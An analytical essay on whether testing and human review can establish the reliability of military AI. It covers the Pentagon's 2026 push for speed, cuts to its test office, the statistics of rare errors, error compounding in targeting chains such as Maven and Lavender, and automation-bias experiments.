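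The example gives their case some support but does not prove it. The task force explored more than 180 possible uses of generative AI, so some general screening was hard to avoid. Experiments with users might also reveal interaction problems that a benchmark would miss. Too little detail has been published to tell whether the tests were weak or merely secret. There was also caution within the department. In 2023 the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, warned that commercial language models had inherent security vulnerabilities and did not recommend them for operational use.

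### A remedy that includes reliability limits

Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on tolerable risks from AI, including how many deaths a society will accept. Armed forces would then have to show, for each specific use, that a system stays within those limits. Khlaaf and Myers West offer safety integrity levels as an example of such a limit.

These critics are therefore on both sides of the wider dispute. They agree with engineers who analyse whole systems that tests must be done in a particular setting, but their call for numerical limits depends on the methods of reliability engineers. Khlaaf made this second demand plainly in a later statement about using language models for targeting, where she wrote that, whatever the level of human oversight, these models fall far short of the reliability and accuracy that defence has long required.

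In the same statement she says that generative AI often produces false outputs "at a rate of 50% accuracy", without naming a model or a task. Her objection to general benchmarks also applies to this figure, because a model that is right half the time on obscure factual questions might be right far more or less often when it summarises a radar log. In an earlier statement, the AI Now Institute, where she and Myers West work, goes further and treats the lack of evidence that military AI can meet safety requirements as a strong reason for a moratorium until such evidence exists. A moratorium would be more appropriate for a language model that chooses targets than for a well-tested program that schedules lorry maintenance.

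### Human error as a comparison

A defender of military AI can reply that people also make fatal mistakes, and that the fair test is whether a system does better than they do. Suppose operators at the air base, working without a classifier, mistook 3 per cent of friendly aircraft for hostile drones. Over 500 friendly flights they would make 15 mistakes, while a classifier with a 2 per cent error rate would make 10, so rejecting the classifier because it still made mistakes would mean accepting five more.

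Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the threshold. Traditional risk analysis did not need it, they say, because human labour could not replace the physics of a nuclear reactor. Their more important reason is that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The operators' 15 mistakes might be scattered across many squadrons and kinds of weather, while the classifier's 10 might all involve a single squadron that flies only at dusk. If that squadron made only 10 flights a year, the classifier would mislabel every one, and the squadron's pilots would be in much greater danger even though the classifier made fewer mistakes overall.

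That is a good reason to compare errors by aircraft, time of day and severity, but a weaker reason not to compare them at all. A government might limit each pilot's yearly risk of death from the base's own defence to one in 10,000. If the existing human process had a risk of one in 100 and an AI system would reduce it to one in 1,000, the AI system would fail the threshold. But refusing it would leave pilots at ten times the risk, unless the base could suspend flights or improve the human process. A commander under attack may therefore need a threshold to judge whether a risk is tolerable and a comparison to find the least bad option available.

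Comparisons can also mislead if they count mistakes per decision. If AI cut the share of wrongly chosen targets from 10 to 5 per cent, but allowed an army to strike 400 targets a day instead of 100, the number of wrong strikes would double from 10 to 20 a day. A commander might answer that the extra strikes would end the war sooner, but an accuracy figure cannot support that claim about strategy. According to Shoker and Dorsey, US forces came close to that rate in the war with Iran, striking more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, with AI helping to generate and rank them. Supporters say that such tools protect civilians by making intelligence and strikes more accurate, but Shoker and Dorsey consider the public evidence for this poor and contested.

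### The case for speed

The US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, made the official case for moving faster in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, defense secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the latest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

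Delay can lead to deaths. Suppose that 20 hostile drones a month approach the air base, that its current classifier misses 20 per cent of them, and that a new one would miss 5 per cent. If testing the new classifier took six months, the current one would miss 18 drones in that time that the new one would have caught. An official who ordered the tests would share responsibility for the damage those drones did, even though no accident report would mention the decision. The department's own under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, thinks it has historically made too little use of AI, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

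The 18 drones have to be weighed against the harm from flaws that the tests would have found. Hegseth gives no estimate of either. He applies one judgement to projects that range from giving three million staff access to commercial models to building agents for battle management, including the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike. A wrong answer usually does much less harm in an office than in that sequence. His wording also lends some support to Khlaaf and Myers West, because he weighs delay against imperfect alignment and not against the chance of striking the wrong people.

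Hegseth's second argument is that the military learns more from using AI than from testing it at length. He wants programmes to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years" and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. This is a serious answer to the problem of drones with unfamiliar shapes, because a test range has no examples of them until the enemy flies one. Real use also shows how operators behave after months of routine and how commanders react under pressure. Hegseth would probably agree with Shoker and Dorsey that a static benchmark is a poor guide to any of this, but they disagree about whether soldiers and civilians should bear the risk while the army learns.

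How much an army can learn depends on the kind of error. The base knows within seconds if a drone gets through, but nobody may ever check the label if the defence destroys a harmless object far away. Rare accidents are harder still to learn from. At the fault tree's rate, with about 41 friendly flights a month, the base would have roughly a 5 per cent chance of seeing even one attack on a friendly aircraft before a monthly update changed the classifier. It could learn faster by recording every wrong label, because it could expect about one a month on friendly aircraft. Somebody would have to review the images, though.

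The memorandum also calls for modular designs that let programmes replace components at commercial speed. A reliability engineer can run a new classifier on the old test images in an afternoon, but assessing the whole system is harder, because a new model may change which warnings operators notice, and earlier exercises may no longer be a good guide. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after such changes, but neither it nor MIL-STD-882E is a statute, so the new board could apparently waive requirements in either.

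Speed and testing need not conflict as much as the word "blockers" implies. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared the department's policies with the practices of leading companies. It found that those companies bring complex systems to market quickly through repeated rounds of testing. The comparison has limits because commercial firms do not have an enemy trying to defeat their products, but it still supports Hegseth's preference for rapid updates, provided that testers take part in each round.

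### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The department has fewer testers to do this than it had in early 2025. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office that Congress created in 1983 to oversee weapons tests independently of the programmes that buy the weapons. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that operational testing is meant to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat, as well as whether it meets its specification. The office therefore does part of what critics of component scores want, although it was not designed to study a whole chain of command.

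In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, includes a breakdown of civilian posts that totals 89 before the order, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. Other accounts of GAO's findings give 126 authorised posts before the cut, so the initial fall was 66 or 76 per cent, depending on the starting figure. By January, the cyber assessment programme had regained nine of its ten posts, while the land warfare team had five, down from 19.

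The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, for several reasons, according to GAO. Using the lower starting figure, each civilian post covered about 3.0 programmes before the cuts, 5.8 just afterwards and 3.8 by January. This crude measure understates the change because it leaves out the lost contractors. A letter published in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes further findings from the audit. Staff reported taking on weapons outside their expertise, and for about two months they had no access to the contractor's central store of test data. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the department's "middle tier" route, meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. Programmes that follow Hegseth's call for speed could easily end up on that route.

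These findings concern weapons in general, and GAO did not measure the effect on AI. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the auditors identified a greater risk of undocumented shortfalls but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. However, when fewer people are looking for problems, the lack of documented ones is weaker evidence that none exist.

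Congress has pushed back through its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. According to GAO (2026), the office was still analysing its workload in June. On 30 July the office's director removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports the department's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth on 12 August to demand the reports' return and an end to the cuts, and asked for answers by 26 August. At the end of August, Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that readers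 still needed a department access card to see the reports.

The department's security concern is plausible, particularly for a classifier, because an enemy who knows which shapes it misses can build drones in those shapes. But the department could withhold such details and still publish how many realistic trials a weapon went through and how often it failed. Without that information, outsiders cannot check a claim that the weapon is reliable, and the public cannot decide whether to tolerate the risk, which is the role Starr gave it.

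## Whether testing can establish the reliability of a learned component

Publishing the Pentagon's test reports would help outsiders check a weapon's reliability only if the tests could measure it. Tests can measure the reliability of a radar or a motor. The same statistical methods can be used on a classifier, but their results are valid only if the trials resemble the conditions of use, which they often don't in war.

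### How many trials a low error rate needs

Suppose a government will accept the air base's classifier only if it mislabels fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000. Testers show it a long series of friendly aircraft and hope to see no mistakes. If its true error rate were p, the chance of n correct labels in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, the testers need a run long enough to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

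(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

n ≈ 3/p

The last column of the table shows how long the base would wait if it tested the classifier only on its 500 friendly flights a year.

| Claim about the error rate | Trials without an error | Time at 500 flights a year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 months |
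| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 years |

Recorded images can shorten testing, but only if each one is a separate trial. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 30,000 images in under 17 minutes. If they all show one aircraft in the same light, they amount to little more than a single trial.

A classifier that meets the limit can still fail the test. One with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half what the government allows, would make at least one mistake in 30,000 trials about 78 per cent of the time. If the testers allowed one mistake, they would need about 47,000 trials to make the same claim.

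Makers of flight software check it mainly through code reviews, automated analysis of the code, and testing, according to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). No accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check software against its safety requirements. The accidents came from the requirements themselves, which supports Leveson's view of where the danger lies. But the checking works because engineers understand how the program behaves in every circumstance, and Bloomfield and Rushby say this is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Without that understanding, a buyer has to depend more heavily on counting trials.

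### What makes a trial representative

The classifier normally gives the same answer each time it processes a given image, so the randomness in these formulas comes from the choice of images. The result holds only if the test images are a random sample of those the classifier will process in use. Engineers call a change in the distribution of images between testing and use "distribution shift".

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson about an Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first used data from a sensor with a slanting view to search for one surface-to-surface missile. When it was given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) carried the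 story in a December news round-up.

The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's own confidence in its answers, not a measured accuracy, so the headline does not show that accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 25. Simpson said that the program had performed well in perfect conditions but gave no figure. Military Times wrote in March 2026 that it scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", although this was a test and not combat. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result does not show which change caused the poor performance.

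Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that such failures occur when too much of the training data comes from one vantage point. A driverless-car company can film more pedestrians, but an air force cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images. These may improve training, but a test on them covers only the variations that somebody thought to include.

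Enemies also disguise themselves, unlike the pedestrians a car must detect. Suppose the classifier passes its 30,000 trials and the other side then introduces a new shape of drone. If that shape makes up 1 per cent of the objects to be classified, and the classifier gets half of them wrong, these mistakes alone produce an error rate of 0.5 per cent, 50 times the limit. An enemy who learns which shape the classifier misses will send more of that shape, so the average error rate on past objects becomes a poor guide. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, not a controlled measurement, but he has a commercial reason to give a higher number.

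The software changes as well. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding objects in images, began in 2017 with video from drones. In an interview with Jon Bateman, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson explains that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms were not suited to the country, to snow or to tanks (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). American staff gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight. This made them more useful, but a test of one version is only indirect evidence about the next. At 500 flights a year, even the weakest claim in the table would take far longer to establish than one of these versions lasted.

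### Why most alerts can be false

A representative test can still mislead a commander who reads the wrong figure from it. Suppose a system scans 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. It detects 90 per cent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other objects. It flags 9 targets and about 50 harmless objects (0.05 × 990 = 49.5), so only about 15 per cent of its alerts are correct. This share is low because real targets are a small share of the objects scanned (a low base rate), as with the drone labels at the air base.

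If the system found all 10 targets, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 15 to 17 per cent. To make nine alerts in ten correct, the maker would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that rate would require testing the system on about 3,000 harmless objects without a false alarm.

This arithmetic helps in interpreting an early result from Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project, reports that the first detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. The detector may have been poor, or real targets may have been rare, and we can't tell which from this figure alone. During one raid, an algorithm also detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. A detector with many false alerts can therefore be useful if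 somebody checks each one.

### Six models in a row

Targeting software often passes one model's output to another. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a visual project published in July 2026 by the casualty-recording group Airwars with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional attack through six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, identification, selection, strike, and assessment afterwards.

In the story, software flags a disused community centre because of unusual lorry traffic. A phone enters the area, and a language model translates a text message from it as "launching soon". The system matches the phone to a man called Christo and scores his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and skips part of it. A drone's recognition software then classifies four people loading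 lorries as men of military age, based on their size and gait, and the analyst urgently recommends a strike.

If an outcome depends on six models that are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, the chance that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each model would have to be right about 98.3 per cent of the time.

Real errors are seldom independent. If all six models failed on the same difficult tenth of cases, the chain would be right 90 per cent of the time. If no two models ever failed on the same case, 60 per cent of cases would contain an error and the chain would be right only 40 per cent of the time. Each model scores 90 per cent in both situations, so testing the models separately cannot show where the chain's accuracy falls between 40 and 90 per cent.

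The chain can do worse than 40 per cent if its models are less accurate in the chain than on the test range. This can happen because each later model receives only the cases that earlier ones selected. A translator may correctly translate 90 per cent of all messages but a much smaller share of those it renders as threats, because real threats are rare and some harmless messages are mistranslated as threats. If the last five models were right only 80 per cent of the time on the cases that reached them, and their errors were independent, the figure for the chain would fall to about 29 per cent.

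Khlaaf gave an example from Gaza in an interview about the project, Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Citing an Associated Press investigation, she said that a language model had misread an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload", and that people had ended up on a target list as a result. Somebody caught the mistake. The example shows that one model's error can become evidence for the next step, and that a later step can stop it.

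Chains can do better than 53 per cent for that reason, and because several sources may inform one decision. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a platform on which people can validate the labels that AI models produce, and reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Requiring two sources to agree turns part of the chain into a parallel arrangement, in which one error is no longer enough to cause a failure. But the sources have to be independent. Christo's online contacts, phone calls and trips past a military base could all result from living in a garrison town, in which case thousands of his neighbours would show the same three signals.

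*Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* clearly explains how errors could accumulate, but its scenario does not measure how often they do. In the interview, Khlaaf put the "baseline accuracy and reliability" of such systems at 30 to 60 per cent, which she considered not really different from indiscriminate targeting. She named no source for the range. Even if the range is right for object recognition, it does not give the share of strikes that hit the wrong people, because many recognition errors never lead to a strike.

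### Figures for systems in use

Her range resembles the most widely quoted figures for Maven, which come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to the Kyiv Independent, Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven does so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow. Later accounts changed the details. Military Times applied the 60 per cent figure to "objects" in general and wrote that the rate falls below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* attributes the drop below 30 per cent to desert terrain such as western Iraq.

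The tank figure seems to be recall, the share of real tanks that the software finds. If so, it does not measure how often Maven labels a lorry or a tractor as a tank, which matters more to civilians. The figure is also at least two years old, and the software has changed since. It still shows how far performance fell in snow, but it is not a useful estimate of Maven's accuracy in 2026.

No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public, although its use has grown rapidly. In September 2026, a Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use the system (Harper, 2026). GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson's account that the platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. At 5,000 targets a day, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still produce one wrong target every two days on average. Six days of use would supply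 the 30,000 cases needed for a strict test, if someone could establish the truth about each one.

Evidence on other recent systems is patchy:

- In a 2025 Air Force exercise, AI tools wrote ten plans of attack in roughly eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write three. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked, Breaking Defense (2025) reports.
- Maven's algorithms sometimes recognised Chinese destroyers after developers adapted them for use on drones, according to Manson, but automatic target recognition on these drones has not been successful overall.
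- The company Striveworks (2026) says its models maintained accuracy across several US Navy vessels as sea conditions changed. Its announcement gives no accuracy figures.
- Clearview AI has offered Ukraine a face-recognition system built on what it says are 2 billion images from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues describe the system's overall reliability as unclear.

Even a better recognition score would not cover everything a commander needs to know. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home; the US military rejected his claim. An object recognition test would count the detection as correct because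 there was a vehicle, but it would not assess the disputed question of whether the people inside were a threat.

### Making a narrower claim

Engineers who accept these limits can still make testing useful by claiming less, for example by restricting the conditions under which the component operates. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defining a region of operation in which the system stays safe and using separate protection to enforce its boundary, as nuclear plants do with limits on pressure and temperature.

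Manson describes a military version of this idea, a "box" of sea that commercial ships have had time to leave. The algorithm would only need to detect objects inside the box, not identify them. The restriction also changes the base rate. If 900 of 1,000 objects in the box are hostile, the detector that catches 90 per cent of hostile objects and falsely flags 5 per cent of the others gives 810 true alerts and 5 false ones, so more than 99 per cent of its alerts are right. The software is no better than before. The result depends entirely on the box being nearly free of civilian and friendly ships, an assumption that one fishing fleet could make false by missing the warning.

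A weapon can check whether it is inside such a box, but other restrictions are harder to enforce. Matviyuk thinks autonomous targeting works well in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets, but a classifier cannot readily flag camouflaged tanks that it has failed to detect.

Engineers can also monitor the component while it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a "guard", a separate component that engineers can strongly assure, to check the output of one that they can't strongly assure. They object to the usual practice of correcting an AI model by adjusting the same model, which they compare to leaving a fox in charge of the henhouse. For example, a monitor that relied on the Air Force program's 90 per cent confidence would have let the program's wrong answers through.

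At the air base, a guard could withhold the label "small drone" from anything that the radar tracks at the speed of a jet. Suppose such guards stopped 99 of every 100 wrong labels, whatever their cause. The classifier would then need an error rate of only 1 in 100 to meet the government's limit, and testers could support that claim with 300 trials instead of 30,000. They would also need about 300 wrong labels to check the guards, and waiting for the classifier to produce them would take about 30,000 images, which would cancel the reduction in testing. They could check a simple speed rule without waiting, by deliberately feeding it wrong labels or by reading its code. But that rule would not catch a friendly helicopter or a slow friendly drone, so reaching 99 per cent would require other guards, and each would sometimes withhold a correct label from a hostile drone.

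Retesting after every update deals with changes in the software, and Directive 3000.09 already requires it for weapons. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls for armed forces to keep testing and refining their models and the way people work with them. Striveworks says it can retrain models within hours, and a computer can run a stored set of test images in that time. But repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. A classifier exactly at the permitted error rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test that allows no errors. If a maker submits 20 such versions, each to a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Reusing the same images is worse, because developers can correct the mistakes they have seen without improving the classifier on other images. The base would need to keep some images secret from the maker, replace them as the enemy changes its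 drones, and count the failed attempts.

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that it is better to ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task when a particular user operates it, and that asking only whether it is reliable is often unhelpful. He would compare people using AI-enabled weapons with people using conventional ones, rather than machines with people. Reliability in this sense can still be expressed as a number, but the trials have to include the operator, who may catch the classifier's mistakes or add to them. At five minutes each, 300 trials would take 25 hours and 30,000 would take 2,500 hours, so the base would have time to show that an operator and a classifier together err less than once in 100 engagements, but probably not less than once in 10,000.

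## Whether a human check makes an unreliable component safe

Testing an operator and a classifier together reflects how armed forces use many of these systems. When critics point to a model's weak score, officials often reply that a person decides whether to approve each recommendation. Directive 3000.09 also requires weapons to let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't specify how often that judgement must catch errors.

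Simple arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of those. Then 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 per cent, of all recommendations are wrong and still get through. Two mediocre barriers together let through fewer errors than either would alone, much as two ordinary radars in parallel are more reliable than one.

The general formula is

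P(error passes) = P(model is wrong) × P(reviewer accepts, given that the model is wrong)

This holds for any model and any reviewer, but people go wrong when they take the last term from another setting, such as the reviewer's error rate when working alone. If reviewers accept 70 per cent of wrong recommendations, the check removes only 30 per cent of the errors, and 7 per cent of all recommendations are wrong and still pass. In the fault tree for the air base, the operator failed to check the flight list on 5 per cent of flights. If a hostile label on the screen raised that figure to 70 per cent, wrong labels and missed checks would coincide about seven times a year instead of once every two years.

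Even when the reviewer is not influenced by the model, their errors may not be independent, because the same images can be hard for both. This is the human version of a common-cause failure. Suppose a fifth of images are hard, and that the model and the reviewer, each working alone, misjudge 42 per cent of the hard images and 2 per cent of the easy ones. Each is wrong 10 per cent of the time overall. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 per cent of images. Because most of their errors fall on the hard images, both are wrong on about 3.6 per cent.

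A reviewer who refused every recommendation would catch every error but make the system useless. Any figure for caught errors therefore needs to be reported with the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer refuses. At the air base, refusing a correct recommendation means not shooting down a hostile drone.

### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias can make people act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Psychologists have also documented the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

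Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, saw advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and gave none in some rounds.

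Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was highest, at 25 per cent, among people with a moderate background in AI, compared with 20 per cent among those with the least and 16 per cent among those with the most. These rates include both good and bad changes, so they cannot go into the formula. The share of changes that were improvements is more useful. Among people who had done badly during practice, it rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

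The experiment may understate automation bias in a real targeting process, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer working through a list of recommendations sees the machine's answer first.

### Experiments with military participants

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the survey group 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

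The human check stops fewer errors than the 90-plus per cent this figure implies, because the figure counts only people who changed their answer to the wrong one. The task had two possible answers, so anyone who had already misidentified the aircraft agreed with the wrong advice from the start, and a safety engineer has to count those errors too. The cadets got 77 per cent right in untimed practice. If they did as well under time pressure, they had already made the same mistake in about 23 per cent of the cases where the advice was wrong, and they switched from the right answer in roughly another 8 per cent. On this rough estimate, about 30 per cent of the model's errors would get past the check, so a model that was wrong 10 per cent of the time would still produce errors in 3 per cent of cases. Members of the public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, so they could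 not provide a useful check.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice at similar rates, about 44 and 45 per cent. These figures probably overstate aversion, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice and there was no reason to change it. The analysis covers 516 rounds, and the cadets would have received AI advice in only about 520 easy rounds.

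The cadets' lower rate of automation bias may be due to their training, which includes decision-making with AI, but the experiment cannot establish this because the cadets also knew more about AI than the public sample and answered three years later. In this line of research, no one has yet randomly assigned soldiers to such training and counted the errors they catch afterwards.

A good test record for a component can weaken the human check, which is a problem for the two-barrier argument. Kahn and colleagues told participants either that the source of advice had undergone extensive testing or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that testing had been extensive (8.5 per cent against 4.6), although the advice was equally likely to be wrong. The researchers regard this as sensible trust in tested systems, and outside the laboratory it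 would be. They also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a maker cuts a model's error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, and reviewers, growing used to good advice, start accepting 25 per cent of its errors instead of 10. Accepted errors would rise from 1 to 1.25 per cent of all outputs.

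People in other military samples have tended to ignore the machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels statistically significantly changed how often the cadets decided correctly. What the stranger carried mattered far more. In one set of films, the cadets did much worse when the object was a camera than when it was a rifle, although a correct label ought to prevent that kind of mistake.

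The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may explain the result. The sample of 81 people was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The cadets could see the stranger for themselves, whereas someone reviewing a score computed from phone records can't see the person being scored. A reviewer who ignores the machine does judge independently of it, but then there is no reason to buy the machine.

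*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest of these studies, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel and a replica of a targeting system's interface. Its abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but giving them more detail removed the difference.

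This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to a computer, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch. If reviewers accepted 60 per cent of a machine's wrong recommendations and 70 per cent of an officer's, they would show aversion to the machine and still miss most of its errors. The effect of the added detail is unclear for the same reason. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, but a higher approval rate makes a system safer only if the extra approvals go to correct recommendations.

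Designers have other ways to make users think. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt users to verify an output independently, while simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes adding deliberate friction to the interface through "reflection machines" and "defeaters", tools meant to encourage critical trust. The argument is philosophical and would need testing. Friction also takes time, which may be what a reviewer lacks most.

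### Lavender and the 20-second review

The 20-second reviews that Shoker and Dorsey cite come from accounts of Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify people as targets for assassination. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported on it on 3 April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). One source in their report, as summarised by Longreads (2024), said that reviewers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and used the 20 seconds only to check that the person was male before authorising a bombing. According to the report, they knew that the system made what its users regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

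The military disputes this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* likewise says that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, though it lists automation bias among the challenges. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

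These claims are partly compatible, because a rule can require a person to decide without specifying how long the person must take. But the length of the reviews is a factual dispute, and the public evidence, which relies heavily on anonymous sources, does not settle it.

If the reported figures were right, a reviewer working without a break would get through 180 targets an hour, 18 of them wrong. The table shows the numbers for longer reviews at the same 10 per cent error rate.

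| Time per target | Targets per hour | Wrong targets per hour | Pass if reviewers accept 10% of errors | Pass if they accept 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 18 | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

What the reviewer checks matters as much as the time spent checking. Lavender gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald. Checking that a target is male does not test whether he belongs to one. If nine in ten of the people Lavender wrongly marked were men, that check would catch about two of the 18 errors and miss 16. Even if the reviewer performed it perfectly, Lavender and the reviewer together would still be wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

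The version that Kahn and colleagues prefer is not obviously more reassuring, because a commander who accepts lower scores can weaken both the automated filter and the human check at once. Suppose a lower cut-off doubles the number of targets and raises the share of errors from 10 to 15 per cent. The number of wrong recommendations then triples, and unless the army adds reviewers, each reviewer has half as much time per target.

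Shereshevsky's main worry is that AI could lead armies to attack many more lawful targets, a problem that error rates don't measure. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could find only so many. In his illustration, a human process identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day. Reviewers who caught every mistake would still approve all 50. One remedy he discusses is to presume an AI-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit, which would give reviewers something to check besides the target's identity.

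### Measuring the pair

A reliability engineer can accept nearly all of this and still want a measured figure. Testers can measure the operator and the classifier together, using the real display and a realistic mix of cases, so nobody has to assume that they err independently. If review time matters, testers can measure the pass rate at 20 seconds, one minute and five minutes, and the base can use the figure that matches its review time.

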